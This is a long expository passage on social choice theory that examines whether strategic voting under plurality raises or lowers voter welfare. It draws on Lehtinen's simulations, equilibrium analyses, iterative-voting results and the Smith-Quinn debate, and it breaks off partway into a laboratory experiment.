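Candidates both gain and lose votes through strategic voting. Lehtinen (2007), in *The welfare consequences of strategic voting in two commonly used parliamentary agendas*, calls the offsetting of these gains and losses counterbalancing. A candidate whom many people consider a good second choice gains many strategic votes and loses few, while one with devoted supporters and many enemies gains hardly any.

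In this fourth invented election, X has the fewest first preferences but is a popular second choice.

| Election four | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 voters | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 15 voters | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 17 voters | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 voters | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 18 voters | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 18 voters | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Total utility | 58 | 40.6 | 48.8 |

Z wins a sincere election with 36 votes, against 34 for Y and 30 for X. The race is so close that voters disagree about who is trailing. Suppose six voters in each row think their favourite is in third place. They also think a tie between the other two is four times as likely as either tie involving their favourite. The remaining voters think their favourite is one of the two leaders, and they vote sincerely.

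Under the expected-gain rule, a doubtful voter whose second choice has utility s deserts when 4s > 2(1 − s) + 1, which simplifies to s > 0.5. The 12 doubtful voters whose second choice is X value it at 0.8, so they switch. The other 24 value their second choice at 0.4 or less, so they stay. X wins with 42 votes, against 30 for Z and 28 for Y.

With the same beliefs under the frontrunner rule, all 36 doubtful voters would switch. Each candidate would gain 12 votes and lose 12, so Z would still win. X wins under the expected-gain rule only because voters consider how much they like their second choice.

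This benefit is different from repairing vote-splitting. X has the highest total utility but would lose a two-way vote to Y by 52 to 48 and to Z by 53 to 47, so no runoff could elect X.

The information a ballot is designed to collect can therefore differ from the information that affects the result. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that range voting can, conversely, lose information about how strongly people care. Its ballots are meant to record how much voters like each candidate, but strategic voters may give one candidate the maximum score and everyone else zero.

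### The simulated voters

Lehtinen tested counterbalancing under plurality in the 2008 study that supplied the expected-gain equations in the introduction. Each simulated election has three candidates and 2,001 voters, the most the available computers could handle. Lehtinen ran 2,000 elections for each combination of settings. Each voter is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings. The program draws three random numbers between 0 and 1 for each voter and assigns them to the candidates in the order of the voter's ranking.

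One parameter sets how strongly intensity correlates with ranking. Intensity means how a voter rates their second choice on a scale from 0 (as bad as the worst candidate) to 1 (as good as the favourite). With no correlation, it averages 0.5 whoever the second choice is. At the strongest correlation, it averages 0.75 among voters who put X second, 0.5 among those who put Z second and 0.25 among those who put Y second. First preferences remain random. X's total utility then exceeds Z's by about 83 on average, more than four times the typical random variation in that gap, so X is almost always the best candidate.

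Each voter sees only a noisy signal of the candidates' real shares of first preferences, with random errors added. At the noisiest setting, the typical error is 1.3 percentage points. In a random electorate of this size, each candidate's real share typically varies by only about one point, so the noise can easily hide the true order.

A separate parameter, σ, sets how much confidence voters have in their signals. It is the size of error that a voter allows for, which may differ from the real one. The voter imagines a bell curve of this width around each candidate's perceived share, and the overlap between two curves determines the chance of a tie. For candidates J and K, the formula simplifies to:

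p(JK) = 2 × Φ(−gap ÷ 2σ)

The gap is the perceived leader's share minus the share of the weaker of J and K. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable falls below x. The results are not literal probabilities of a tie, but they don't need to be, because only their ratios matter.

A voter sees the candidates at 34%, 33.5% and 32.5%, and their favourite is third. The table shows how confidence changes the voter's decision.

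| Error the voter allows for (σ) | How much likelier a tie between the top two is than one involving the favourite | Intensity needed to desert |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 points | 1.5 times | above 0.86 |
| 0.5 points | 4.6 times | above 0.45 |
| 0.1 points | about 200 billion times | above practically 0 |

Voters who are unsure about the race abandon their favourite only for a second choice they like almost as much, while very confident voters switch to anyone they prefer to the worst candidate, which is the frontrunner rule that Smith and Quinn programmed. Counterbalancing therefore requires voters to have some doubt about the race.

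However, strategic voters must not be badly wrong about which options can win. In one of the three-voter examples in the 2007 study of parliamentary agendas, where members hold a series of two-way votes, a voter wrongly believes that her favourite would lose the final vote, so she votes against it in the first round. This leaves both her and the group worse off. In another example, where beliefs are more accurate, two strategic voters each lose 0.1 in utility while the third voter gains 1, which shows that strategic voting can raise total utility even when the strategic voters themselves lose.

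### How much plurality improves

Plurality voting with sincere voters does badly in this model when intensity and ranking are strongly correlated. Lehtinen (2010) points out in *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting* that X is nearly always the best candidate but has no advantage in first preferences, so X wins only a third of the elections. In *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, Ianovski and colleagues (2022) summarise Lehtinen's plurality results as a utilitarian efficiency of about 35% with sincere voters and as much as 95% with strategic ones.

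They add that the effect is weaker when the correlation is lower. Sincere plurality also makes fewer mistakes in that case, so there is less to correct. With no correlation, it should elect the best of three candidates about two-thirds of the time, close to the 66% that follows from Smith's exact results.

The 95% figure is the top of a range, and the basic version of the model gives weaker results. In that version, signals contain only first preferences, and voters often desert a favourite because of what they believe about the race, with little regard to how much they like the alternative. A voter who thinks the favourite has exactly zero chance of tying for first place expects to gain nothing from a sincere vote, and so deserts even if the second choice is worth only 0.00001 on a scale where the favourite is worth 1 and the worst candidate 0. Such votes carry no information about how strongly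 the voter cares. They also hurt X, because X's supporters often wrongly conclude that X is out of the race.

Lehtinen considers this behaviour unrealistic. Ralph Nader won votes in the 2000 US presidential election even in districts where the two main candidates were close, and Lehtinen doubts that all those voters were irrational. Some may have seen little difference between the main candidates.

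Lehtinen therefore made two changes. One was a threshold, under which voters desert only for a second choice with an intensity above 0.2. The other was to add information about intensity to the signals:

signal = λ × share of first preferences + (1 − λ) × share of total utility + random error

Voters learn only about first preferences when λ is 1, as in the basic version, and only about total utility when λ is 0. Efficiency under plurality was considerably higher at λ = 0 than at λ = 0.8, where signals contain only a little intensity information. Combining λ = 0 with the threshold made efficiency very high and brought plurality close to approval voting, which still did slightly better. With the threshold but no intensity information in the signals, efficiency was clearly lower.

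A rough calculation shows why the combination works so well. At the strongest correlation and λ = 0, the signals show X at about 36%, Z at 33% and Y at 31%. If Y's supporters are confident and have no threshold, half switch to X and half to Z. X then wins the two-way vote only about half the time, because intensity no longer affects anyone's vote. With the threshold, a fifth of the Y supporters who put Z second stay with Y, while all those who put X second still switch. This gives X an average lead over Z of 3.3% of the electorate, enough to win about 93% of elections.

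Intensity has a more visible effect in the approval-voting version, where voters use the same tie probabilities to decide whether to approve a second candidate. With the least confident voters, the strongest correlation and signals based only on first preferences, about 87% of voters approved their second choice when it was X, about 50% when it was Z and about 12% when it was Y.

The results for the most confident voters (σ = 0.1 points) are less reliable because the program, to save time, looked up probabilities in a table that returned exactly zero beyond a cutoff. At this σ, the program treats a tie as impossible whenever the weaker candidate trails the leader by more than 1.6 points, which happens often. In the approval-voting version at the strongest correlation, all three tie probabilities were zero in 42% of cases, compared with none when σ was 0.5 points. Voters choose only their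 favourite when they see no chance of any tie, so the results move back towards those of sincere plurality. Lehtinen advises caution about these runs and also regards such confidence as unrealistic, since a poll of 1,000 people has a typical error of about 1.5 points.

The improvement does not appear in every model. Wilson (2013), in *Welfare implications of strategic voting*, a work-in-progress report that cites Lehtinen, compared sincere voting with five kinds of strategic behaviour under plurality and three other rules. Average utility was at least slightly lower under all five. Wilson drew preferences independently and uniformly, so no candidate was systematically a well-liked second choice. One of the five behaviours, the frontrunner rule, does not depend on preference intensity. The simulations therefore leave out much of what produces Lehtinen's gains, but they show that strategic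 voting does not always produce them.

### What voters would need to know

Lehtinen's best results for plurality depend on information that an ordinary poll does not collect. At the strongest correlation, a poll of first preferences shows roughly a three-way tie. Signals with λ = 0 show X ahead because they use total utility instead of support. Total utility also defines the best candidate, so voters in these runs already have a good idea of who should win.

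Lehtinen concedes that no single source provides this information but argues that voters pick up some of it indirectly. They may know that a candidate is popular in one region and hated elsewhere, or that one is moderate or extreme. Voters who expect others to vote strategically also have reason to expect a well-liked candidate to do better than first preferences suggest.

A series of polls could have a similar effect. In election four, a poll of voting intentions taken after the 12 voters switched would show X in the lead, even though nobody had asked about intensity. Voters could therefore plausibly have some information about how strongly others care, but such indirect clues seem closer to λ = 0.8 than to λ = 0, and plurality did considerably worse at 0.8. Lehtinen does not measure how much real voters know about the strength of other people's preferences.

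### When only some voters are strategic

Counterbalancing might also fail if some groups vote strategically and others do not. Lehtinen tested this in the 2010 chapter. When a random half of the electorate was strategic and signals contained no information about intensity, strategic voting still helped, but efficiency never exceeded about 70%.

Which voters are strategic matters more. Plurality did best when the only strategic voters were those who put X second, since all the strategic votes then went to the candidate who was usually best. When only X's supporters were strategic, they could only take votes away from X, and efficiency fell below the sincere level at strong correlations. It fell further when the only strategic voters were those who put Y second. Lehtinen calls the result a catastrophe when everyone was strategic except the voters who put X second. When the program chose two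 of the six voter types at random to be strategic, strategic voting still raised efficiency on average.

Lehtinen replies that strategic voters in the bad cases mostly hurt themselves. If X's supporters desert X while everyone else votes sincerely, they help defeat their own favourite, and they would stop if they knew how the others were voting. On this view, harmful strategic voting should be rare under plurality because it doesn't benefit the voters who do it.

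The reply assumes that voters discover their mistake, and a footnote in the same chapter gives a reason to doubt that they do. If X's supporters switch to Y and Y wins, the result seems to confirm their belief that X had no chance. M's supporters are in a similar position in election two.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Calling X the best candidate in election four requires adding up the utilities of different people, and many theorists of voting reject such sums. *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform* (Laiho, 2026) traces the objection to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued that the intensities of people's preferences can't be compared because nobody can observe them. The economist Roger Myerson similarly argued that people's choices reveal what they want for themselves, but that nobody can choose between being one person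 under one outcome and another person under a different one.

Lehtinen accepts that reliable measurements are impossible, but denies that this rules out comparisons in a simulation. The comparison is part of the utilities the researcher assumes, and is independent of the voting rule. If the researcher uses the same utilities for every rule and every kind of behaviour, the comparison cannot favour one of them by treating the same voters differently. This answers the charge of unequal treatment, but it does not show that the assumed utilities are right. If voters who dislike X cared far more about elections than everyone else, X might not be the best candidate.

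Lehtinen checked for this problem in the 2008 study by stretching the utility scales of voters who put X second and shrinking those of voters who put Y second, then doing the reverse. For example, shrinking a scale by half turns utilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 into 0.65, 0.5 and 0.35, while the matching stretch turns them into 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. The voter's ranking and relative intensities stay the same, so votes do not change, but the voter counts for less or more in the total. Efficiency changed in both versions, yet strategic behaviour remained beneficial. The check covers the most obvious way of tilting the comparison for or against X, but not every way.

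Lehtinen also argues that theorists who reject intensities as unobservable should have the same doubts about rankings. Once people vote strategically, a ballot no longer reveals even whom they like best. To infer rankings from votes, a researcher would have to know the voters' intensities, their beliefs and their willingness to vote strategically. This is a strong argument against reading preferences from election results, but a survey can ask people to rank the candidates, and Lehtinen agrees that intensities are harder to discover than rankings.

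Finally, Lehtinen argues that one person, one vote would be hard to justify if some people had a much greater stake in the result than others, so no voter's utility should count more than twice as much as another's. The 2008 electorates break this limit, because the utility gap between a voter's best and worst candidates can be anything from almost 0 to almost 1. In the main runs, however, the size of the gap is unrelated to how the voter ranks the candidates, so these differences largely cancel out among 2,001 voters.

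## The case that the effect has no fixed direction

Smith, Quinn and Lehtinen each programmed one way for voters to form beliefs about who can win. Game theorists look instead for voting equilibria, in which the result confirms the voters' beliefs. Plurality elections with three or more candidates usually have several equilibria. Some produce a better winner than sincere voting and others a worse one, so we can't predict whether voters gain or lose just from knowing that they are strategic.

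### Why almost any candidate can win

In a Nash equilibrium, no voter could get a better result by changing only their own vote. Bailey and Tovey (2024), in *Impact of Tie-Breaking on the Manipulability of Elections*, give a short proof that with at least three voters, any candidate can win a plurality election in some Nash equilibrium. Suppose 100 people all vote for the same candidate. If one of them switches, the candidate still wins 99 to 1, so nobody gains by switching. Thompson, Lev and colleagues, in *Empirical Analysis of Plurality Election Equilibria* (2013), point out that this is true even if every voter ranks that candidate last.

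Such an equilibrium is implausible because it depends on voters being certain how everyone else will vote, which makes each of them indifferent about their own vote. Voters in Myerson and Weber's model are unsure of the result and follow the expected-gain rule, so they have a reason to prefer one vote to another. Even then, there are usually several equilibria.

### Two similar candidates and one rival

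In this fifth invented election, A and B appeal to the same 60 voters and have equally many first preferences.

| Election five | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 voters | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 30 voters | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 voters | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Total utility | 62 | 66 | 40 |

If voters expect A and C to lead, B's supporters switch to A, who wins by 60 to 40. B gets no votes, which confirms the belief that B could not win. If voters expect B and C to lead, A's supporters switch to B, who wins by the same margin. With the same preferences, either A or B can win, depending on which candidates voters expect to lead.

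A and B can also both stay in the race. Suppose voters expect C to lead and A and B to tie for second, so that each is equally likely to tie with C. A's supporters then gain more by helping A beat C than by helping B beat C, because they prefer A. Likewise, B's supporters gain more by helping B. Everyone therefore votes sincerely, C wins, and A and B tie for second as expected.

| What voters expect | Votes for A, B and C | Winner | Total utility |
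|---|---|---|---|
| A and C lead | 60, 0, 40 | A | 62 |
| B and C lead | 0, 60, 40 | B | 66 |
| A and B lead | 30, 70, 0 | B | 66 |
| C leads, A and B are level | 30, 30, 40 | C | 40 |

Compared with sincere voting, strategic voting therefore either raises total utility by 22 or 26 here or leaves it unchanged. In election two, it can lower total utility but never raise it.

Maurice Duverger argued that plurality elections tend to become contests between two parties, a pattern known as Duverger's law. In *Making Votes Count* (1997), Gary Cox calls equilibria with two viable candidates Duvergerian and those in which second and third place are nearly level non-Duvergerian. He tells them apart by dividing the third-placed candidate's votes by the runner-up's, which gives a ratio near 0 in a Duvergerian equilibrium and near 1 in a non-Duvergerian one. The ratio in New York's 1970 Senate election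 was 0.66, which fits neither type well.

The three-candidate equilibrium in election five breaks down easily. If A and B are very unlikely to tie for first place, B's supporters should switch once a tie between A and C seems more than 1.25 times as likely as one between B and C. In a large electorate whose voters know the candidates' support well, a small lead for A over B is enough to meet that condition. Matthias Messner and Mattias Polborn, as summarised by Thompson and colleagues, found that only two-candidate equilibria survive when officials may miscount some votes.

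Myerson and Weber proved that at least one voting equilibrium always exists, but they did not explain how voters would find one. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein make this objection in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014), and add that voters would have to do difficult probability calculations even to check whether they were in one.

### When voters can act in groups

Voters might escape a bad equilibrium by switching together. When A wins election five, 70 of the 100 voters prefer B and could elect B if they all agreed to. A strong equilibrium is a set of votes in which no group of voters, of any size, can make all its members better off by changing their own votes. Sertel and Sanver showed in 2004 that the strong-equilibrium outcomes of voting games are generalised Condorcet winners.

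Under plurality rule with an odd number of voters, if a majority prefers another candidate to the winner, its members can elect that candidate by voting together, so the result is not a strong equilibrium. If everyone votes for the Condorcet winner, the voters who prefer any given rival are a minority and cannot elect that rival, so this result is a strong equilibrium.

Emery and Wilson credit the plurality result to Messner and Polborn and give an example with seven voters. Two rank the candidates A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, B, A. C wins a sincere election with three votes. If A's two supporters switch to B, the Condorcet winner, B wins by four to three. This is a strong equilibrium because no group of voters can change their votes and get a result they all prefer. When there is no Condorcet winner, there is no strong equilibrium.

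Even perfect coordination does not always raise welfare. Perfectly coordinated voters elect the best candidate in elections two and five, but in election three they elect R instead of the much better S. In election four they elect the Condorcet winner, Z, which undoes the welfare gain from electing X through Lehtinen's counterbalancing.

Voters can also end up in a bad equilibrium when they all want the same thing. Xia (2016), in *Quantitative Extensions of the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Strategic Agents*, studied elections in which one option is correct, every voter wants to choose it, and each has imperfect evidence about which it is. Under plurality, sincere voting is an equilibrium, and a large electorate that votes sincerely almost always chooses correctly. But in the worst equilibrium, voters do no better than a random guess. This happens, for example, if everyone always votes for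 the same option regardless of their evidence.

### A slight preference for honesty

Thompson and colleagues tried to rule out implausible equilibria by assuming that voters slightly prefer to vote sincerely. Their voters value the five candidates at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and gain an extra millionth of a point from a sincere vote. The bonus is too small to outweigh any chance of improving the result, but it leads voters who cannot affect the result to vote sincerely. This eliminates the equilibrium in which everyone votes for a candidate they all dislike.

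The researchers generated 1,000 elections with 10 voters and random preferences, then used a computer to list the equilibria in which voters do not randomise. Each election had more than a million such equilibria without the bonus. With it, every election had 30 or fewer, the median was three, and about 1% had none.

| Result | Share of elections |
|---|---|
| Sincere voting elects the best candidate | 59% |
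| At least one equilibrium elects the best candidate | 70% |
| At least one equilibrium elects the worst candidate | 7% |
| A Condorcet winner exists | 55% |
| Sincere voting elects the Condorcet winner | 49% |
| At least one equilibrium elects the Condorcet winner | 51% |
| Every equilibrium elects the Condorcet winner | 36% |

Strategic voters therefore do better than sincere ones if they reach the best equilibrium, but they can also do worse. Only 4.4% of the elections had a single possible winner. The equilibrium winners tended to be good candidates. On average, 72% of them were at or above the median in the voters' average ranking, compared with 57% without the honesty bonus.

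Bailey and Tovey looked for the worst equilibrium that a similar preference for honesty allows. Suppose that 65 of 98 voters rank A first and B second, while the other 33 rank C first. If everyone votes sincerely, A wins by 65 to 33. But if 34 of A's supporters vote for B, B wins with 34 votes, against 33 for C and 31 for A, even though nobody ranks B first. None of those 34 can safely switch back to A alone, because B and C would then tie on 33 votes, and the tie-breaking rule in this example favours C.

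Bailey and Tovey measure the damage with the price of anarchy, here the sincere winner's quality divided by that of the worst equilibrium winner. They define quality as the number of first preferences, so B's quality is zero and the price of anarchy is infinite. On a rescaled version with a maximum of 3 for three candidates, plurality scores about 2.33 if a fixed list settles ties. It scores 3 if officials settle them by lot, because even a candidate whom every voter likes best can then lose.

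The infinite figure exaggerates how much voters could lose. If A's supporters like B almost as much as A, they lose very little when B wins. These equilibria are also hard to imagine in a large election. Bailey and Tovey prove that, with a fixed tie-breaking list, a candidate who would not have won under sincere voting can win by at most one vote. With a larger margin, strategic voters could return to their favourites without changing the result, and would do so because they prefer to vote honestly. Thompson and colleagues' first experiment relies on the same logic, so it is more informative about committees than about parliamentary constituencies.

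Thompson and colleagues also ran 50 elections in which voters knew only how common each set of preferences was. Uncertainty gives every voter some chance of being decisive, so the honesty bonus matters much less. Most of the equilibria had two surviving candidates, and most elections had ten such equilibria, one for every pair of the five candidates. The researchers proved that, with a small enough honesty bonus, any two candidates can become the frontrunners unless everyone is certain to prefer one of them to the other. This is true even if every voter prefers some third candidate to both.

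Smith's and Quinn's strategic voters can therefore both be in equilibrium. Smith's 39% VSE for five candidates is the average result if each of the ten pairs is equally likely to become the frontrunners. The best of the ten equilibria would nearly always elect the best candidate, who only needs to face an opponent he or she can beat. Smith and Quinn disagree about which of these equilibria voters reach.

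### Voters who respond to uncertain polls

Meir and colleagues model voters who reach an equilibrium step by step. The voters see the current vote totals and allow for an error of up to r votes, but they don't assign probabilities to the possible results. They abandon their candidate if some other vote could improve the result and could not make it worse. Voters whose candidate seems to have no chance therefore switch to their favorite among the possible winners.

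In the researchers' example, a poll shows candidates a, b and c with 45, 40 and 15 votes. A supporter of c who allows for an error of ten votes concludes that only a and b can win, and votes for whichever of them they prefer.

The amount of uncertainty can decide who wins. In election one, sincere voting gives C 40 votes, A 35 and B 25. If B's supporters allow for an error of between about 4 and 14 votes, they think A can still win but B can't, so they switch to A, and A wins. If they allow for less, they think C is certain to win and see no point in switching. If they allow for more, they still hope that B can win. In both of those cases they stay with B, and C wins.

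If voters start by voting sincerely and then revise their votes one at a time, the process always ends in an equilibrium. The leading candidate's total never falls, and candidates who drop out of contention never return, so each voter can switch only a limited number of times.

Meir and colleagues simulated this process with 108 combinations of preference model, number of voters and number of candidates, and with 225 sets of real preferences. Strategic voting was most common at intermediate levels of uncertainty, where more than 75% of voters ended up supporting two candidates. In almost every preference model, winners were better when there was more strategic voting, measured both by total utility and by how often the Condorcet winner won. When voters differed in their uncertainty, winners were about as good, and small parties kept some of their votes, as they do in real elections.

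These gains probably depend heavily on the sincere starting point, which serves the same purpose as Quinn's honest polls. Election five shows that a sincere start is not always enough. If all voters allow for the same error, A and B either both stay in contention or both drop out, so voters don't unite behind either one and C wins.

### Worst cases and averages

Computer scientists have also tried to prove limits on how much strategic voting can help or harm. They usually study iterative voting, in which voters start with sincere votes and then take turns changing them, but only if the change immediately produces a winner they prefer. Unlike Meir and colleagues' voters, these voters know the exact vote totals.

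Brânzei and colleagues (2013) found that plurality does very well on this test if a winner's quality is the number of voters who rank that candidate first. The winner of any equilibrium reached in this way has at most one fewer first preference than the sincere winner. Voters switch only when a single vote can change the result, so a candidate who starts further behind never wins. The same team found much larger losses under the Borda count.

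However, first preferences leave out most of what voters care about. In *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, Kavner and Xia (2021) repeated the analysis with utilities for second and lower choices and found that the worst possible loss grows in proportion to the number of voters. A sixth invented election, based on their proof, shows how this happens. Ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet.

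| Election six | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 voters | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 33 voters | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 voters | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 17 voters | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total utility | 57 | 41.5 | 48.5 |

Sincere voting gives A and B 33 votes each and C 32, and A wins the tie. One of the 17 C supporters who prefer B to A can elect B by switching to B. One of the 15 who prefer A then switches to A to restore A's victory, and the two groups keep alternating until all 15 have switched. One more switch to B then elects B by 49 votes to 48, and total utility falls from 57 to 41.5.

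By Brânzei and colleagues' measure there is no loss, because A and B have equally many first preferences. A loss appears only when lower preferences are counted, because B's supporters find A acceptable while A's supporters rank B last. In an election ten times as large, the total loss would also be about ten times as large, so the loss per voter would stay at about 0.16.

Kavner and Xia also calculated the average effect under an impartial culture and found that strategic voting improves the result. As in election six, supporters of the trailing candidates decide a near-tie between two leaders, and the leader preferred by a majority wins. But in an impartial culture, the two leaders' own supporters cancel out on average when total utility is compared. The comparison therefore depends on the other voters, and the result changes only when more of them prefer the new winner to the old one.

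These findings are compatible because one describes the most harmful possible set of preferences and the other describes an average over all sets. As the number of voters, n, grows, the probability of a near-tie falls in proportion to 1/√n, while the gain when one occurs rises in proportion to √n, so the expected total gain stays roughly constant. With three candidates and utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, that total is about 0.17, which makes the average gain per voter very small in a large electorate. Voters who respond to polls only when a single vote would change the winner therefore have almost no effect on large elections.

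The average effect can also be negative. Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, studied electorates in which only four of the six possible rankings occur.

| Ranking | Chance that a voter has it |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | q |
| B, C, A | q |
| C, B, A | 0.5 − q |
| C, A, B | 0.5 − q |

The value of q lies between one third and one half, so A and B are the likely leaders. In a large electorate with an even number of voters, strategic voting raises average welfare if q is below 0.4 and lowers it if q is above 0.4. With an odd number of voters, it raises welfare for every q in the range.

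One extra voter can reverse the result because strategic voting produces large gains and large losses that nearly cancel. When A and B are nearly tied, B is the better candidate, because A's supporters rank B second while B's supporters rank A last. Strategic voting sometimes replaces A with B, a large gain, but it replaces B with A about as often. Details such as how ties arise determine whether the small remaining effect is positive or negative. If one candidate is clearly ahead in first preferences, the average effect shrinks to almost nothing as the electorate grows.

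Bailey and Tovey consider iterative voting too restrictive because it treats an election as open to strategy only if a single voter can change the result. They find an infinite price of anarchy, whereas Brânzei and colleagues find a loss of at most one vote, although both measure quality by first preferences. The results differ so much because Brânzei and colleagues count only equilibria that voters can reach from sincere votes through iterative voting. In Bailey and Tovey's example, A starts 32 votes ahead of C, so no voter would take the first step towards electing B.

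### When more voters gain but total utility falls

In the work that found slightly lower average utility under five kinds of strategic behaviour, Wilson and Emery also compared the numbers of voters who gained and lost. Under two of the five, voters who gained, meaning they preferred the new winner to the sincere one, usually outnumbered those who lost. In one, people vote in turn and each works out how everyone after them will respond. The other is the regret-limiting behaviour that Emery and Wilson studied. Voters who lost outnumbered those who gained under the frontrunner rule and under two versions of a simpler strategy, in which people choose the best reply to the votes they currently see.

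A small election in Emery and Wilson's paper shows how a majority can gain while total utility falls. The election uses the Borda count, but the arithmetic applies to any rule. Strategic voting replaces the sincere winner with a candidate whom three of the five voters rank one place higher and the other two rank two places lower. If each place is worth one point, the majority gains three points in total and the minority loses four.

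Wilson's summary does not separate plurality from the other voting rules. Limiting regret leaves the sincere result unchanged under plurality, so any change in welfare from it must come from the other rules. The choice of utilities may also explain part of the loss. Some simulations used random utilities, but others took them from the voting rule. For plurality, that means 1 for a voter's favourite and 0 for everyone else. On that scale, the sincere winner is always the best candidate, so strategic voting can never improve the result.

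## Where voters get their idea of who can win

When a plurality election has several equilibria, the result depends on which candidates voters see as the frontrunners. Changing only this assumption, from Smith's arbitrary frontrunners to Quinn's poll leaders, can turn a large welfare loss from strategic voting into a gain.

### Smith and Quinn on arbitrary frontrunners

Smith and Quinn argued about this in February 2017 in the Center for Election Science's online discussion group. Quinn objected that Smith's strategic voters all relied on "completely arbitrary frontrunners" and added, "It was a start, but it's wrong."

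Smith conceded that the assumption might exaggerate the problem but argued that real frontrunners often are arbitrary. Donald Trump led the 2016 Republican primaries because he was famous and stood out from a field of similar rivals. Jeb Bush was an early frontrunner because of his family name and the money it attracted. Iowa votes early and by a different method from most states. A candidate who does well there becomes a frontrunner, while a comparable candidate who does badly fades. In state legislative elections, the Democrat and the Republican are frontrunners from the start, often because a single party boss chose them. Smith added that frontrunners tend to keep their status because strategic voters have no reason to support anyone else, even in a poll.

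Quinn replied that fame and apparent wealth had helped get people to take Trump seriously, but that those people then either preferred him to the others or didn't. Quinn therefore considered an honest poll with random errors a reasonable approximation.

Smith's two main examples fit his model less well than he suggests. Bush's campaign failed, as Smith says, so money did not keep him in front. Smith also says that polls showed Trump losing a two-way race against John Kasich, and that Trump won because his opponents were split. Under the frontrunner rule, everyone who preferred the second-placed candidate to Trump would have voted for that candidate, so the opposition would not have stayed split. The 2016 primaries look more like vote-splitting among voters who were not strategic enough.

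The example of party nominees is stronger, because many voters know little about a state legislative candidate except the party. But voters can infer from the party label roughly what the candidate stands for and how well the party usually does, whereas Smith's simulated frontrunners are random in every respect.

Smith also pointed out that a poll with enough random error picks the frontrunners at random, so his method is the limit of Quinn's as the error grows. Quinn agreed, and Smith accepted that some smaller error must be more realistic but doubted that it was worth the complications. He had considered using a poll when he wrote the program in 1999 and 2000. He would have had to justify the size of the error as one more setting, and because voting rules use different ballots, random errors might distort the poll more under one rule than under another. The second problem doesn't arise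 in a study of plurality alone, where the poll is a simple count of first preferences.

### How much the source of the frontrunners matters

A new calculation, not taken from Smith or Quinn, shows how much it matters where voters get their idea of the frontrunners. Suppose there are m candidates and a very large number of voters, n, whose utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

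Each utility has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. Each candidate's total utility therefore has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √(n/12), and the totals follow a bell curve. Let e(m) be the average value of the highest of m random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.564 for two draws, 0.846 for three and 1.163 for five. On average, the best candidate's total exceeds a random candidate's by:

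gain from the best candidate = e(m) × √(n/12)

VSE is the actual winner's average gain over a random candidate, divided by this amount.

The gain under sincere voting depends on how much more utility voters get from their favourite than from the other candidates. A voter's favourite among m candidates has an average utility of m/(m+1). The others average half as much, because their utilities are spread evenly between zero and the favourite's. Each extra first preference therefore raises a candidate's expected total utility by m/(2(m+1)).

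The vote totals vary by chance around n/m. They behave like m independent draws with a standard deviation of √(n/m), shifted so that they add up to n. On average, the winner therefore receives e(m) × √(n/m) votes more than n/m. Multiplying these extra votes by the utility that each one indicates gives:

gain from the sincere winner = m/(2(m+1)) × e(m) × √(n/m)

Dividing by the gain from the best candidate cancels both e(m) and n:

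VSE of sincere plurality = m/(2(m+1)) × √(12/m) = √(3m)/(m+1)

This is 75% for three candidates and 65% for five. The simulation library *Election Simulator 3000* gives 75.1% and 65.0% when it reproduces a 1977 table by Weber.

Now suppose that all voters are strategic and that the frontrunners are two candidates chosen at random. The election becomes a majority vote between them, so the formula applies with m = 2. It gives √6/3, which equals √(2/3), or about 82% of what an infallible choice between the two would gain. The infallible choice gains 0.564 × √(n/12), so:

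VSE with random frontrunners = √(2/3) × 0.564 ÷ e(m)

This is 54% for three candidates and 40% for five. As in Smith's results, most of the loss comes from how the frontrunners were picked, because even always choosing the better of two random candidates out of five scores only 0.564 ÷ 1.163, or 49%.

If an accurate poll of first preferences picks the frontrunners instead, the winner's gain has two parts. The poll leaders are better than the average candidate, and the majority vote then tends to choose the better of the two. The second part depends on how close the leaders were in the poll, so the scores in the table are averaged numerically over all possible gaps. The same method works for polls with errors.

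| | Three candidates | Five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere voting | 75% | 65% |
| Strategic voting, accurate poll | 81% | 77% |
| Strategic voting, poll errors as large as the real spread in support | 76% | 68% |
| Strategic voting, random frontrunners | 54% | 40% |

With five candidates, the two leaders in an accurate poll are on average 46% of the way from a random candidate to the best one, and the vote between them adds another 31 percentage points. If the frontrunners are instead picked at random, they average 0% on this scale, and the vote between them adds 40 points.

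Smith's strategic voters score 39% with five candidates, while Quinn's reach at most 86% with six. When voters identify the frontrunners from an accurate poll instead of at random, the score rises from 40% to 77%. That 37-point increase would close most of the gap between Smith's and Quinn's results, although their electorates also differ in other ways.

When poll errors are as large as the real spread in support, the size Quinn used, strategic voting does only slightly better than sincere voting in this electorate. Its advantage disappears when the errors reach about 1.1 times the spread with three candidates, or 1.3 times with five. If polls are instead accurate in some elections and the frontrunners are arbitrary in others, strategic voting helps on average as long as the arbitrary cases make up less than about 23% of elections with three candidates, or 34% with five.

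How accurate a poll must be depends on how much the candidates differ in support. In a random electorate of a million voters with three candidates, each candidate's share would typically be within about 0.05 percentage points of one third. A poll of 1,000 people has an error of about 1.5 points, so it would pick the frontrunners almost at random, as Smith assumed. In real elections, candidates' shares often differ by many points, which ordinary polls can detect.

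### Laboratory elections with and without polls

In a laboratory, researchers can set voters' preferences by paying them according to who wins, and then vary what the voters know. Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, divided students at the University of Iowa into groups of 14 voters. The team included Myerson and Weber, and the experiment was meant to test their theory of voting equilibria. The table gives each voter's payment and, in the last row, the total payment to the group.

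| | Orange wins | Green wins | Blue wins |
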